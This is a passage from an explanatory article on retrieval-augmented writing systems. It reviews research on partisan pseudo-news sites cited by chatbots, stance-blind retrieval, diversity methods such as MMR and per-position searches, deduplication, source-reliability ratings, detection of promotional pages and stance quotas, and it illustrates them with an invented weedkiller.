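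ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so these rates would be 17 answers and seven. The smaller differences, such as Claude's 50% against Gemini's 41.7%, amount to a couple of answers and could easily be chance. Because NewsGuard built the test around particular sites, the 48.2% doesn't measure how often such sites turn up in answers about elections generally.

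Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may reflect the number of pages available more than any preference in the models. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2%, so no answer cited partisan sites from both sides. This means that any slant from one side's sites was not offset by the other's.

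NewsGuard has a financial interest in this problem because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. *Politico* published the audit but didn't repeat it independently.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, found something similar a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability. The top of the answer described the Democrat Sean McCann as having the most detailed published plan and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories the *Beacon* had published were about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive race, and NPR couldn't find out who ran them. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to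 Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

Conservative groups use the same format. One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind the *Alaska Navigator*. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) reports that the *Courier*, in California, describes its mission as transparency but doesn't disclose its owner on its website.

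Huo also found that Google's products did not promote the sites that ChatGPT picked up. A search company can evidently keep such sites out of its answers, although Google may have ranked them too low to be cited, without recognising what they were.

Foreign propaganda is a useful comparison. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's claim that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was filling the web with falsehoods to influence chatbots. Guerra and colleagues cite a later audit that blamed data voids instead, meaning that chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites because reliable pages were scarce, not because the web had been flooded.

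A test by NPR and NewsGuard is consistent with this. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists and fact-checkers have probably written about the best-known of these stories, so a chatbot can find a rebuttal. But a race for one seat in Congress may get so little coverage that a chatbot finds few sources other than the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.

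### When a company's own page is a proper source

Excluding every page whose publisher has an interest in the subject would make articles worse. A company is often the best source for facts that it decides or must declare, such as a product's price, ingredients or recall date. An article that gives the recommended dose of Verdacide should cite the label rather than a gardening blog that paraphrases it.

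Under Wikipedia's rules, an article may use what a company has published about itself if the material isn't unduly self-serving, makes no claims about others, and isn't the article's main basis. A vendor's ranking of its rivals fails the first two conditions. "Kills nine dandelions in ten" may be true, but the article should take it from the trial report, which also gives the following spring's count.

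A company's page is also the right source for the company's side of a dispute. If a consumer magazine says Verdacide harms bees and the maker has replied, leaving out the reply biases the article against the maker. The writer should attribute the reply to the maker and rely on independent research for whether Verdacide harms bees.

The same distinction would have helped with the question about Michigan. McCann's campaign website is a good source for his plan on affordability, and a reader who sees the site's name knows whose views it represents. But the claim that his plan is more detailed than his opponents' would need evidence from their plans as well.

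## Retrieving viewpoints that an ordinary search misses

Removing promotional pages doesn't add viewpoints that the search missed. If no query retrieves a page that recommends mowing higher instead of spraying Verdacide, the article will lack that advice however carefully the system chooses among the other pages. Finding that advice requires changing either how the retriever compares texts or the queries the system sends.

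### Why opposed pages look alike to a retriever

Many retrievers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. During training, the model learns to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The system calculates the vectors of its documents in advance. When a query arrives, it calculates the query's vector and returns the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

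A text's subject tends to affect its vector much more than its stance does. Take three sentences:

- "Verdacide gets rid of dandelions in lawns."
- "Verdacide does not get rid of dandelions in lawns."
- "Our cricket ground has looked immaculate since the groundsman switched to Verdacide."

The first two contradict each other, but they share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors will probably be close together. The third agrees with the first, but it is mostly about a cricket ground, so its vector will probably be further away.

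Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, deleted words from queries one at a time to measure how much each word affected similarity. Each query combined a claim with an instruction, such as to find arguments supporting it. In the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the claim's words accounted for 75.2% of the changes in similarity, and deleting the words that specified a side made hardly any difference. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments the model retrieved were on the right topic but took the wrong side.

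### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998, is a standard way to make search results less repetitive. It reorders documents that a search has already found, choosing them one at a time by this rule:

next document = arg max over *D*ᵢ in *R* \ *S* of [ *λ* Sim₁(*D*ᵢ, *Q*) − (1 − *λ*) max over *D*ⱼ in *S* of Sim₂(*D*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ) ]

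*R* is the set of documents found, *S* is the set chosen so far and *Q* is the query. Each remaining document *D*ᵢ gains points for resembling the query and loses points for resembling the chosen document most like it. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the gain and the loss.

Suppose the system has already chosen a shop's page in favour of Verdacide. Two candidates remain, with invented similarities:

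| Candidate | Similarity to query | Similarity to shop's page | Score, *λ* = 0.5 | Score, *λ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University: the dandelions come back (against) | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.025 | 0.675 |
| Groundsman: the pitch looks immaculate (for) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.590 |

With a relevance weight of 0.5, MMR selects the groundsman's page, and the article has two supporters and no opponent. With a weight of 0.9, it selects the university's page, but only because that page is closer to the query. A page from a second shop, with a similarity of 0.86 to the query and 0.90 to the page already selected, would have scored 0.684 and been selected instead.

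MMR still helps against copies. It would rank most of the 12 reprints of Verdacide's press release lower because they closely resemble one another. But it can't recover a page that the first search missed, as Song, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *MULTI3IR*.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a benchmark that tests whether a search finds every side of a contentious question, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. Its 3,208 questions come from debates and opinion surveys. Each has 2.3 perspectives on average, usually one for and one against. A search succeeds only if its first five results, each a passage of about 100 words, together contain all the perspectives. A small language model labels the perspectives in each passage, and its labels matched human ones 87.6% of the time.

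The best retriever succeeded on 39.51% of the questions when it searched Sphere, a collection of 906 million web passages. About two-thirds of the passages it returned contained at least one perspective, so it was better at finding relevant passages than at finding all sides. The missing perspectives were usually in the collection. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several other retrievers, the pool contained every perspective for 89% of the questions. Searches that found only one side usually found the supporting side.

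Chen and Choi also tested MMR and a second remedy, in which GPT-4 wrote several perspectives on the question and the system searched for each separately, then took results from each search in turn. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the first five results covered every perspective. BM25 retrieves text by matching words, and Contriever by comparing vectors.

| Collection and retriever | Ordinary search | MMR | Separate searches |
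|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.20 | 8.03 | 10.39 |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.37 | 15.54 | 14.84 |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.74 | 25.38 | 26.24 |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.64 | 33.55 | 33.74 |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.59 | 21.18 | 24.96 |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.44 | 26.56 | 24.83 |

MMR raised coverage in four of eight cases, including two combinations with an older retriever, and separate searches raised it in six of the same eight. The gains were mostly small. GPT-4 wrote both the queries and most of the benchmark's perspectives, which may have helped the two match.

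The other benchmark, PIR, tests whether a retriever returns the side specified in a query. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) assembled 7,494 queries from six datasets. Each topic has at least two versions that differ by a few words, such as "supports" and "opposes", and each version has its own correct document. The score is the share of a topic's versions for which the correct document appears in the first five results, averaged over topics. The best retriever scored 44.3%. When the researchers left the side out of the query, the top relevant document was a supporting one 58.5% of the time on average, although the collection was balanced.

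Zhao and colleagues suspected that the few words stating a perspective were getting lost in the rest of the query. Their remedy changes the query's vector *q* using the perspective's vector *p*:

*q*ₚ = *q* − ((*q* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²) *p*

This subtracts the part of *q* that points in the direction of *p*. For example, if *q* is (3, 4) and *p* is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The average score rose to 46.0%, or to 46.4% when the researchers changed the documents' vectors in the same way.

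The paper describes the method as emphasising the perspective, but the formula removes the perspective's component. Adding the perspective's vector to the topic's vector, nearly the opposite operation, scored 45.8%. Projection may well help a little, but these results don't show why.

In a test with 30 essay topics, documents supporting the wrong side apparently led GPT-3.5 away from the side it was told to argue. The researchers correlated each essay's sentiment with the assigned side, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Essays written without search scored 16.1, those using ordinary retrieval scored −2.4, and those using projection scored 18.5 or 20.9.

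### Teaching an embedding model about stance

Sparacino and colleagues trained embedding models to be more sensitive to stance. Each training example contained a query, an argument that the model should retrieve and one that it shouldn't. At first, every wrong argument was on the right topic but took the opposite side. Training on these examples reduced Qwen3-Embedding-8B's share of wrong-side results from 33.5% to 3.9% on the main evaluation set.

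But 11.7% of the results were now on the requested side of a different topic. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse". For example, a search for arguments against Verdacide might return an argument against school uniforms.

They corrected this by making two-thirds of the wrong arguments off-topic. They also had a language model rewrite some arguments so that the wording stayed similar but the conclusion no longer followed. For instance, "Verdacide killed nine dandelions in ten, so it works" might become "Verdacide killed nine dandelions in ten, but that doesn't show it works". The share of off-topic results fell to 7.8%, and 84.5% of the results had the right topic and the right side.

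With the corrected training, two less capable models returned fewer off-topic arguments but more from the wrong side. Adding a standard reranker, a second model that reads each query and document together, didn't help. In one test, adding it to the Qwen model after that model's first training raised the share of wrong-side arguments from 2% to 35.3%.

This improves on the methods of 2024, but the tests used isolated arguments with a clear stance, whereas a web page may argue for both sides. Someone who relies on a commercial search engine also can't replace its retriever, so a stance-aware model would be most useful to them for searching pages that their system has already downloaded.

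### A separate search for each position

A system that can't change the retriever can still change the queries, for example by listing the positions on a question and searching for each one. STORM also used perspectives to produce extra queries, but its perspectives were specialities rather than positions. Searching by position can work because retrievers tend to return passages that agree with the query. Chen and Choi confirmed this by using the supporting perspective as the query and then the opposing one. Each time, the results shifted towards the side in the query.

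The method depends on choosing the right positions. Song and colleagues tested retrievers on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. One question was why so few foods are blue, and perspectives on it include the rarity of blue pigments and how people react to blue food. The first ten results from the best ordinary search covered 28.8% of such perspectives. When the researchers used the correct perspectives as queries, coverage was between 44.4% and 57.1%, depending on the retriever.

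Queries written by a language model did much less well. They raised coverage from 21.8% to 25.8% with one retriever, left it about the same with another and lowered it from 28.8% to 22.1% with the third. The correct perspectives had a built-in advantage, because Song and colleagues had used them as search queries to collect the documents. These perspectives are also parts of an explanation, not opposing stances, so the figures are weak evidence about disputes.

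Finding more positions doesn't guarantee that the model will write about them. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) generated ten answers to each of 200 open-ended questions. Rewording the query several times or applying a form of MMR hardly made the answers more varied. In their system, the model reviews the viewpoints it has covered, proposes a new one, searches for evidence and writes an answer from that viewpoint. The answers were roughly twice as varied as those from a model that didn't search, and quality fell by less than 2%. But some of that variety was between separate answers, and an article has to fit the viewpoints into a single text.

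A model that must keep proposing viewpoints may invent some. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the viewpoints their method proposes are hypothetical until the search grounds them in evidence. Of 30 poor answers they examined, 40% had drifted from what the user wanted and 17% focused on side issues. An article-writing system could give a position a heading only after finding a source that takes that position.

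Fringe pages can still get in. If a query asserts that Verdacide is a government plot and one blog says so, the retriever will probably find that blog, which an ordinary search would have left out. The system may then treat the blog's claim as a significant view. None of these experiments measured how often this happens. The system still has to judge how much weight to give the position, because one matching page shows only that somebody holds it.

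Cost is easier to predict. Five positions need about five times as many searches as one, and the model has more pages to read.

### Searching for criticism

A search for criticism needs less preparation because the system starts from a claim it is about to make. Before writing that Verdacide clears a lawn of dandelions, the system could search for "dandelions came back after Verdacide". This adds at least one search for every claim it checks.

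Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested agents on small, generated fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. Some documents supported the right answer to a question and others supported a wrong one. In one condition, the user suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, which lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. The share of runs in which Luna's search returned any evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 points, partly because Luna tended to put the suggested name in its queries.

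Xiao and Yu then told the agents to search for evidence against their leading answer. Accuracy rose by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 for GLM-5, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents more often. GLM-5 opened them only slightly more often, so the instruction may have changed how it used evidence more than what it found. Telling Qwen3-Next instead to read at least one source for each candidate answer hardly changed its accuracy.

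These questions each had one right answer, so the results may not carry over to disputes about values. Searching for criticism can also create a slant. Almost every product has some complaints against it, and a system that looks for criticism only of favourable claims will collect a one-sided set of objections. It should also look for criticism of the critics' claims.

Another of their results suggests collecting the pages before the agent starts to form a view. When agents searched for themselves, putting a document that supported the wrong answer first made nearly all the models more likely to adopt that answer. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence at once, they detected an order effect in only one model of ten. (The agents that received everything also didn't have to spend searches finding it, so the comparison isn't purely about order.)

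### Searching in other languages

In an international dispute, the missing side may have made its case in another language. *CocoonBench* (2026) reports that agents can fail to search in all the languages a question requires, even if they can read evidence in another language.

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested models on territorial disputes. Their answers in different languages agreed more when they retrieved documents in several languages than when they retrieved only documents in the question's language. Answers that agree can still share the same slant. The models also varied much more in how they cited documents in languages with little material online.

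Translating the question may not be enough to retrieve local viewpoints. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of the citations for questions in Russian, while the most cited Russian-language outlet received 2.2%. For Spanish questions about mental health, *Sources of Truth* (2026) found that only 11.3% of citations came from countries where Spanish is a national language. Many of the cited pages were translations published by the US government, which presented an American viewpoint in Spanish. To find sources from Mexico, a system may have to restrict its search to Mexican sites.

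Local sources can have their own biases. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million articles from state media, notes that one state's media can dominate the sources in a language. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) reports that Wikipedia's volunteer-written English, Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portray their own side in wars as more powerful or more active, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions portray theirs as less powerful or less active. Searching in another language therefore adds another framing, which the article may need to attribute.

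### Agents that explore rival hypotheses

A deep research agent can explore several hypotheses before settling on one. In *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes up to five hypotheses when a question could lead in several directions. The system investigates each hypothesis in a separate search branch, gathering evidence for and against it. The model then compares the branches and either answers or starts another round.

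On a set of hard factual questions, branching raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five complete searches and keeping the most confident answer scored 58.3%, so most of the gain came from searching more than once. But with another model, Kimi-K25, branching took 132.5 tool calls per question, compared with about 205 for five complete searches. On open-ended research tasks, which are closer to writing an article, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 4.9 points over a single search.

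Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, let the agent follow a single line of research but block conclusions that would be hard to undo. In one version, the agent may accept a conclusion only if:

*I* × (1 − *T*) < threshold

*I* is an estimate of how irreversible the conclusion is, based on how far it would narrow the alternatives, how much contrary evidence it would suppress and how much work it would take to undo. *T* is an estimate of how likely later research is to expose a contradiction. With a threshold of 0.35, a conclusion with *I* = 0.6 passes if *T* is 0.5, because *I* × (1 − *T*) is 0.30, but not if *T* is 0.2, because the product is then 0.48. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws it and whatever depended on it.

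The method cut premature conclusions by 59.1% and raised the share of important findings in the reports by 3.6 percentage points, but took 14% longer. The agent still did worse when it began from the least plausible of five beliefs. On one benchmark, it found 17.9% of the important findings from that start, compared with 19.6% normally. Without the method, it found 12.9% from that start and 16.2% normally.

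Neither study measured viewpoint coverage. Both systems keep alternatives open mainly to find out which is right, and then drop the weaker ones. That suits a factual question, such as whether Verdacide kills dandelions permanently. If the question is whether a town should ban it, dropping alternatives would remove positions that the article needs, so the system should keep the evidence for each one until the writing stage.

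### Views with little presence online

A search cannot find a view that nobody has published. People who are content with dandelions, for example, may never write about them. Hu and colleagues warn that minority views may remain under-represented even when a system searches for each viewpoint separately.

Searching a different collection can help if the missing view is recorded there. In Chen and Choi's tests, the pooled results from Wikipedia contained every perspective for only 63% of the questions, compared with 89% for the web collection. For a local dispute, responses to a public consultation or the minutes of council meetings may be worth searching, since they rarely rank well in a general search. Opinion surveys are particularly useful because they record the views of people who don't publish anything.

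If these searches also find no published account of a group's position, the model can write that in the article. This is more honest than including a guess at what the group would say, and a reader who knows of a source can then supply it.

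## Sifting and balancing sources before drafting

A wider search finds more viewpoints, but it also brings in more copies, advertisements and unreliable pages. Sifting means removing, down-weighting or choosing among the retrieved documents before the model writes from them. A sensible order is to remove copies first, then rate sites for reliability, look for promotional pages, and choose a balanced set from the rest. Any of these steps can remove a page that the article needs.

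### Removing copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many articles' matches. Most of the matches came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication. Only eight of the 150 pairs they labelled were press releases, though press releases may be more common among pages about products.

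Copies matter because some models treat repetition as confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose less, from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. When a note identified the three reports as reprints of one story, Gemini accepted none of the claims. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story.

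Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that open models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

The usual way to find copies is to split each text into overlapping runs of five words and count the runs that two texts share. Two measures are common:

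similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

containment = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

*A* and *B* are the sets of runs in the two texts. Similarity is the number of runs the texts share divided by the number of distinct runs across both, and Metales and colleagues looked for pairs scoring at least 0.6. Containment is the number of shared runs divided by the number in the shorter text. *ContinuousBench* (2026) first removed exact copies from a news collection, then deleted the shorter article in each pair with containment of at least 0.80.

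Suppose the press release for Verdacide, an imaginary weedkiller, has 300 runs. A shop that prints the first two-thirds of it has a similarity of 200/300, or 0.67, and counts as a copy. A trade magazine prints the whole release and adds 300 runs of its own reporting. Its similarity is 300/600, or 0.5, so it counts as a separate source even though half its text is the manufacturer's. Containment is 1 because the magazine includes the whole release, so under the other rule the system deletes the release and keeps the magazine. This preserves the magazine's reporting, but the draft may then attribute the manufacturer's claims to the magazine.

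Sifting passages instead of whole articles would help. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) describes a method that compares each new passage with the most similar ones already kept and estimates how much new information it adds to decide whether to keep it.

The word-matching method fails on rewritten articles. Metales and colleagues built a detector that caught 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and roughly the last third of their text. It caught none of 200 articles reworded by a language model, and this held for all three models tested. They had more success checking for new names, because a rewrite adds few people, places or organisations to the original, while independent reporting usually adds several. This check separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only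 17% of real articles that derived from a shared source.

Even so, removing the copies that these methods can find made a model much less likely to accept false claims. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the false claims spread through copies, 14% when they spread through rewrites and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The filtering also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2 in the same test.

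Deduplication removes more pages in some languages than in others. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that one procedure removed 22.4% of an Armenian news collection but 0.9% of a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. Before deduplication, a list of Armenian sources may therefore contain far fewer independent ones than a Russian list of the same length.

### Rating sites for reliability

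The best-known ratings come from people. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). Raters' expertise seems to matter. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-experts called about 95% of mainstream news sources trustworthy, while journalists judged 30% of them not credible.

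Journalists can't rate every site on the web, so several groups have tested whether language models can do it. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. Their main error was rating reliable sites as unreliable, which GPT-4o mini did for 33% of them. All three models made this error substantially more often with right-leaning sites. A filter built on their ratings would have removed conservative views from sites that NewsGuard considers reliable. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages may be out of date.

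Little-known sites are a separate problem, because a model may have only the name to judge them by. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) summarises an audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated sites from their names alone. The larger models tended to refuse to rate obscure sites, and the smaller ones made more errors. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with experts' ratings, so a second model's rating is a weak check on the first.

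Eldifrawi and colleagues hid the site's name and had a model judge the articles, giving recent ones more weight. On 300 sites, this predicted a site's level of factual accuracy correctly 95% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an earlier method that relied more on what the model already knew. Most of the earlier method's errors were on 30 new sites. But the new method needs a batch of articles from each site, and the researchers tested it only in English. In *CrediBench* (2025), adding the links between sites to their text and history raised the share of sites correctly classed as credible or bad from 56% to 85%.

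Models may also judge less well in languages with little written material. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), models checked whether answers had complied with requests for misinformation. They usually agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, but their agreement was notably lower and less consistent in Igbo.

A system that has rated its sources can multiply each page's relevance score by a weight for its type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this on 120 health documents and ten queries, using hand-set weights of 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, even though every misleading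 document had a low-weight label.

Those weights put small sources at a disadvantage. Suppose a village gardening society's page answers a question about Verdacide exactly, with a relevance of 0.90, and a government page barely touches on it, with a relevance of 0.40. If the system doesn't recognise the society, its page scores 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315 and the government page scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The society's page ranks lower because the society is obscure, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

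Another option is to give the model a list of trusted sites and ask it to prefer them. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested this on an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. Adding the list to the prompt raised the share of citations that went to listed sites only from 12% to 21%. To enforce a list, developers will have to use software that drops other results before they reach the model.

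Strict enforcement can leave more questions unanswered. Einarsson and colleagues also tested the service with only its own archive of expert-written articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013. Reviewers found that 48.5% of these answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of answers from web search. When an answer fell short, the model usually responded that the archive lacked the information. However, 35% of the reviewed web answers cited at least one source that a reviewer flagged, mostly as untrustworthy.

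A single rating for a whole site can mislead. The news site Vísir received several of the flags for untrustworthiness, but every one concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes in a separate section. Blocking Vísir would also exclude its newsroom's reporting. The rubric in *SourceBench* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring individual pages from 1 to 5.

Filtering sources by reliability can also remove one side of an argument. Of the Icelandic outlets in a national survey that the service cited, only two had nationalist-leaning audiences, and reviewers had flagged both. The flags may have been justified, but a filter that dropped those outlets would have left an article about the European Union without any of the surveyed outlets that nationalist readers favour. A careful editor would want to find their arguments in more reliable sources.

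### Detecting promotional pages

A reliable site can publish promotional pages, so a system has to check the page as well as the site. The simplest detectors check tone. Wikipedia's Tone Check model warns new editors when they add what its community calls peacock language, such as "legendary". The plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's task tracker, was to show a warning only when the model's confidence was at least 90%. A threshold this high reduces false warnings but misses milder puffery.

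Tone Check covers 17 languages, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Request* says that the model's precision must be checked before each further language is added. *Determine language support for Tone Check (v1)*, also on Phabricator, lists easy access to suitable evaluation data as one criterion for choosing the first languages. This is prudent, but a writing system that borrowed the model would have no tested detector for most of the world's languages.

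Tone is also a poor guide to who paid for a page. A manufacturer's product sheet may be dry, while a gardener with nothing to sell may write enthusiastically. Some detectors therefore use other signs. *CHASM* (2026), on hidden advertising in Chinese social media, lists a focus on one brand and links hidden in pictures or comments. It notes that ordinary posts often mention several brands, including competitors. The single-brand sign would fail on a vendor's list of "the ten best weedkillers", which names nine rivals so that it can rank the vendor's own product first.

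Advertorials are advertisements made to look like articles. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in three news sites carried adverts leading to deceptive advertorials, usually on a separate site. The study's detector flags a page only if its structure resembles an advertorial and security services also consider its site suspicious. Requiring both should reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss an advertorial on a respectable company's website. The study also left out paid articles that news outlets publish as their own content, which are the most likely to be accepted when sources are screened by site rating.

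A third approach is to detect pages optimised for AI systems to cite. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set of 3,200 texts: ordinary pages by people, pages that a language model had polished or written without trying to attract AI citations, and optimised pages. It measured detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds most of the optimised pages and flags few others.

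The best existing detector, which counted words and word pairs, scored 0.880, but flagging every page would have scored 0.770 because most of the test pages were optimised. The detector was also partly picking up language-model writing rather than optimisation. Among pages that nobody had optimised, its false-alarm rate was 55.8 percentage points higher for those written by a language model than for those written by people. A filter like this would be more likely to wrongly flag a small charity's website if the charity had used a chatbot to write it.

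Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of texts to raise its score when someone optimised a page and keep it the same when a model only polished one. F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.944, and the gap in false alarms between machine and human writing fell from 26.3 points to 10.8.

When optimised pages are uncommon, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 pages are optimised, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 81 optimised pages and 91 that aren't. These figures are invented, but 90 in 1,000 is close to the 8.9% of pages that Chu and colleagues' detector flagged in real search results. Even a correctly flagged page may not be promotional.

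These errors are a good reason not to delete every page that a detector flags. In its instructions to the model, *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) labels pages as normal evidence, fallbacks that the model may use only if cleaner sources can't support the answer, or high-risk pages that the model must not use or cite. The fallback label would suit Verdacide's own website, which an article may need for the recommended dose.

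### Selecting pages by stance

Independent, reliable, unpaid pages can still all take the same side. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of the most direct remedy, which is to label each page's stance and give each stance a fixed number of places.

The researchers wrote 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, such as selling birth control without a prescription. For each topic, they took a collection that contained arguments for both sides and added two to seven short documents that argued for only one. A language model wrote these documents from real source passages. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and concluded, after settling disagreements, that all were one-sided and that the sources supported their claims, so fact-checking would not have flagged them.

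The system retrieved five documents per question and a model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered from them. A second model then labelled each answer, and the researchers averaged the labels:

*s* = (1/*n*) × Σ *v*

Here *v* is +1 for an answer that supports the proposal in the question, 0 for a neutral answer and −1 for one that opposes it. The number of valid answers, *n*, excludes refusals, blocked answers and labels the software couldn't read. If 90 of 200 valid answers are in favour, 60 neutral and 50 against, *s* is (90 − 50)/200 = +0.2.

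The score describes a batch of answers as a whole, so it can miss one-sidedness in individual ones. If 100 answers gave only arguments in favor and 100 gave only arguments against, *s* would be zero even though every reader had seen only one side.

With no added documents, the score was +0.043. It then moved steadily in the direction of whatever the researchers added:

| Added documents' share of the topic's arguments | Score when they support | Score when they oppose |
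|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The share is an average over topics. For a topic with 30 original arguments, seven added ones make up 7/37, or 18.9%. Added arguments made up a larger share of what the model read than of the collection. At the highest level, an average of 1.7 of the five documents retrieved, or about 35%, were added supporting ones.

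### How the quota works

To label documents, Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier that runs on the user's own computer. They started from RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained it further on 1,898 documents labelled as for, against or neutral, and always tested it on topics it hadn't seen. Its F1 score was 0.973 on neutral documents and about 0.85 on each side. Most of its errors mistook one side for the other, the worst kind of error when balancing sources.

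The system then chooses five of the 50 top-ranked documents:

1. From the first 20, it takes up to two documents for, two against and one neutral, in order of rank.
2. If a stance is short, it looks for more of that stance in ranks 21 to 50.
3. If there are still fewer than five documents, it ignores stance and fills the remaining places by rank.

Finally, the model receives an added instruction that warns that the documents may be unbalanced and directs it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side, without letting one long or emphatic document determine its conclusion.

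Suppose someone asks whether a town should use Verdacide in its parks. Among the first 20 pages, ranks 5 and 12 are neutral, rank 9 is against and the other 17 are in favour. The next opposing page is at rank 34. In the first step, the system takes ranks 1 and 2 for, rank 9 against and rank 5 as the neutral page. It is one opposing page short, so it goes down the list and takes rank 34. Here is what happens if the pages against are scarcer still:

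| Opposing pages in the top 50 | Ranks chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 9 and 34 | 1, 2, 5, 9, 34 | 2 for, 2 against, 1 neutral |
| Rank 9 only | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 3 for, 1 against, 1 neutral |
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 for, 1 neutral |

In the second row, there is no second opposing page, so the spare place goes to the page at rank 3, another supporting page. In the last row, the quota picks the same five pages as an ordinary search. The model is still instructed to weigh both sides, but it has pages from only one. The system would do better to search again for opposing pages.

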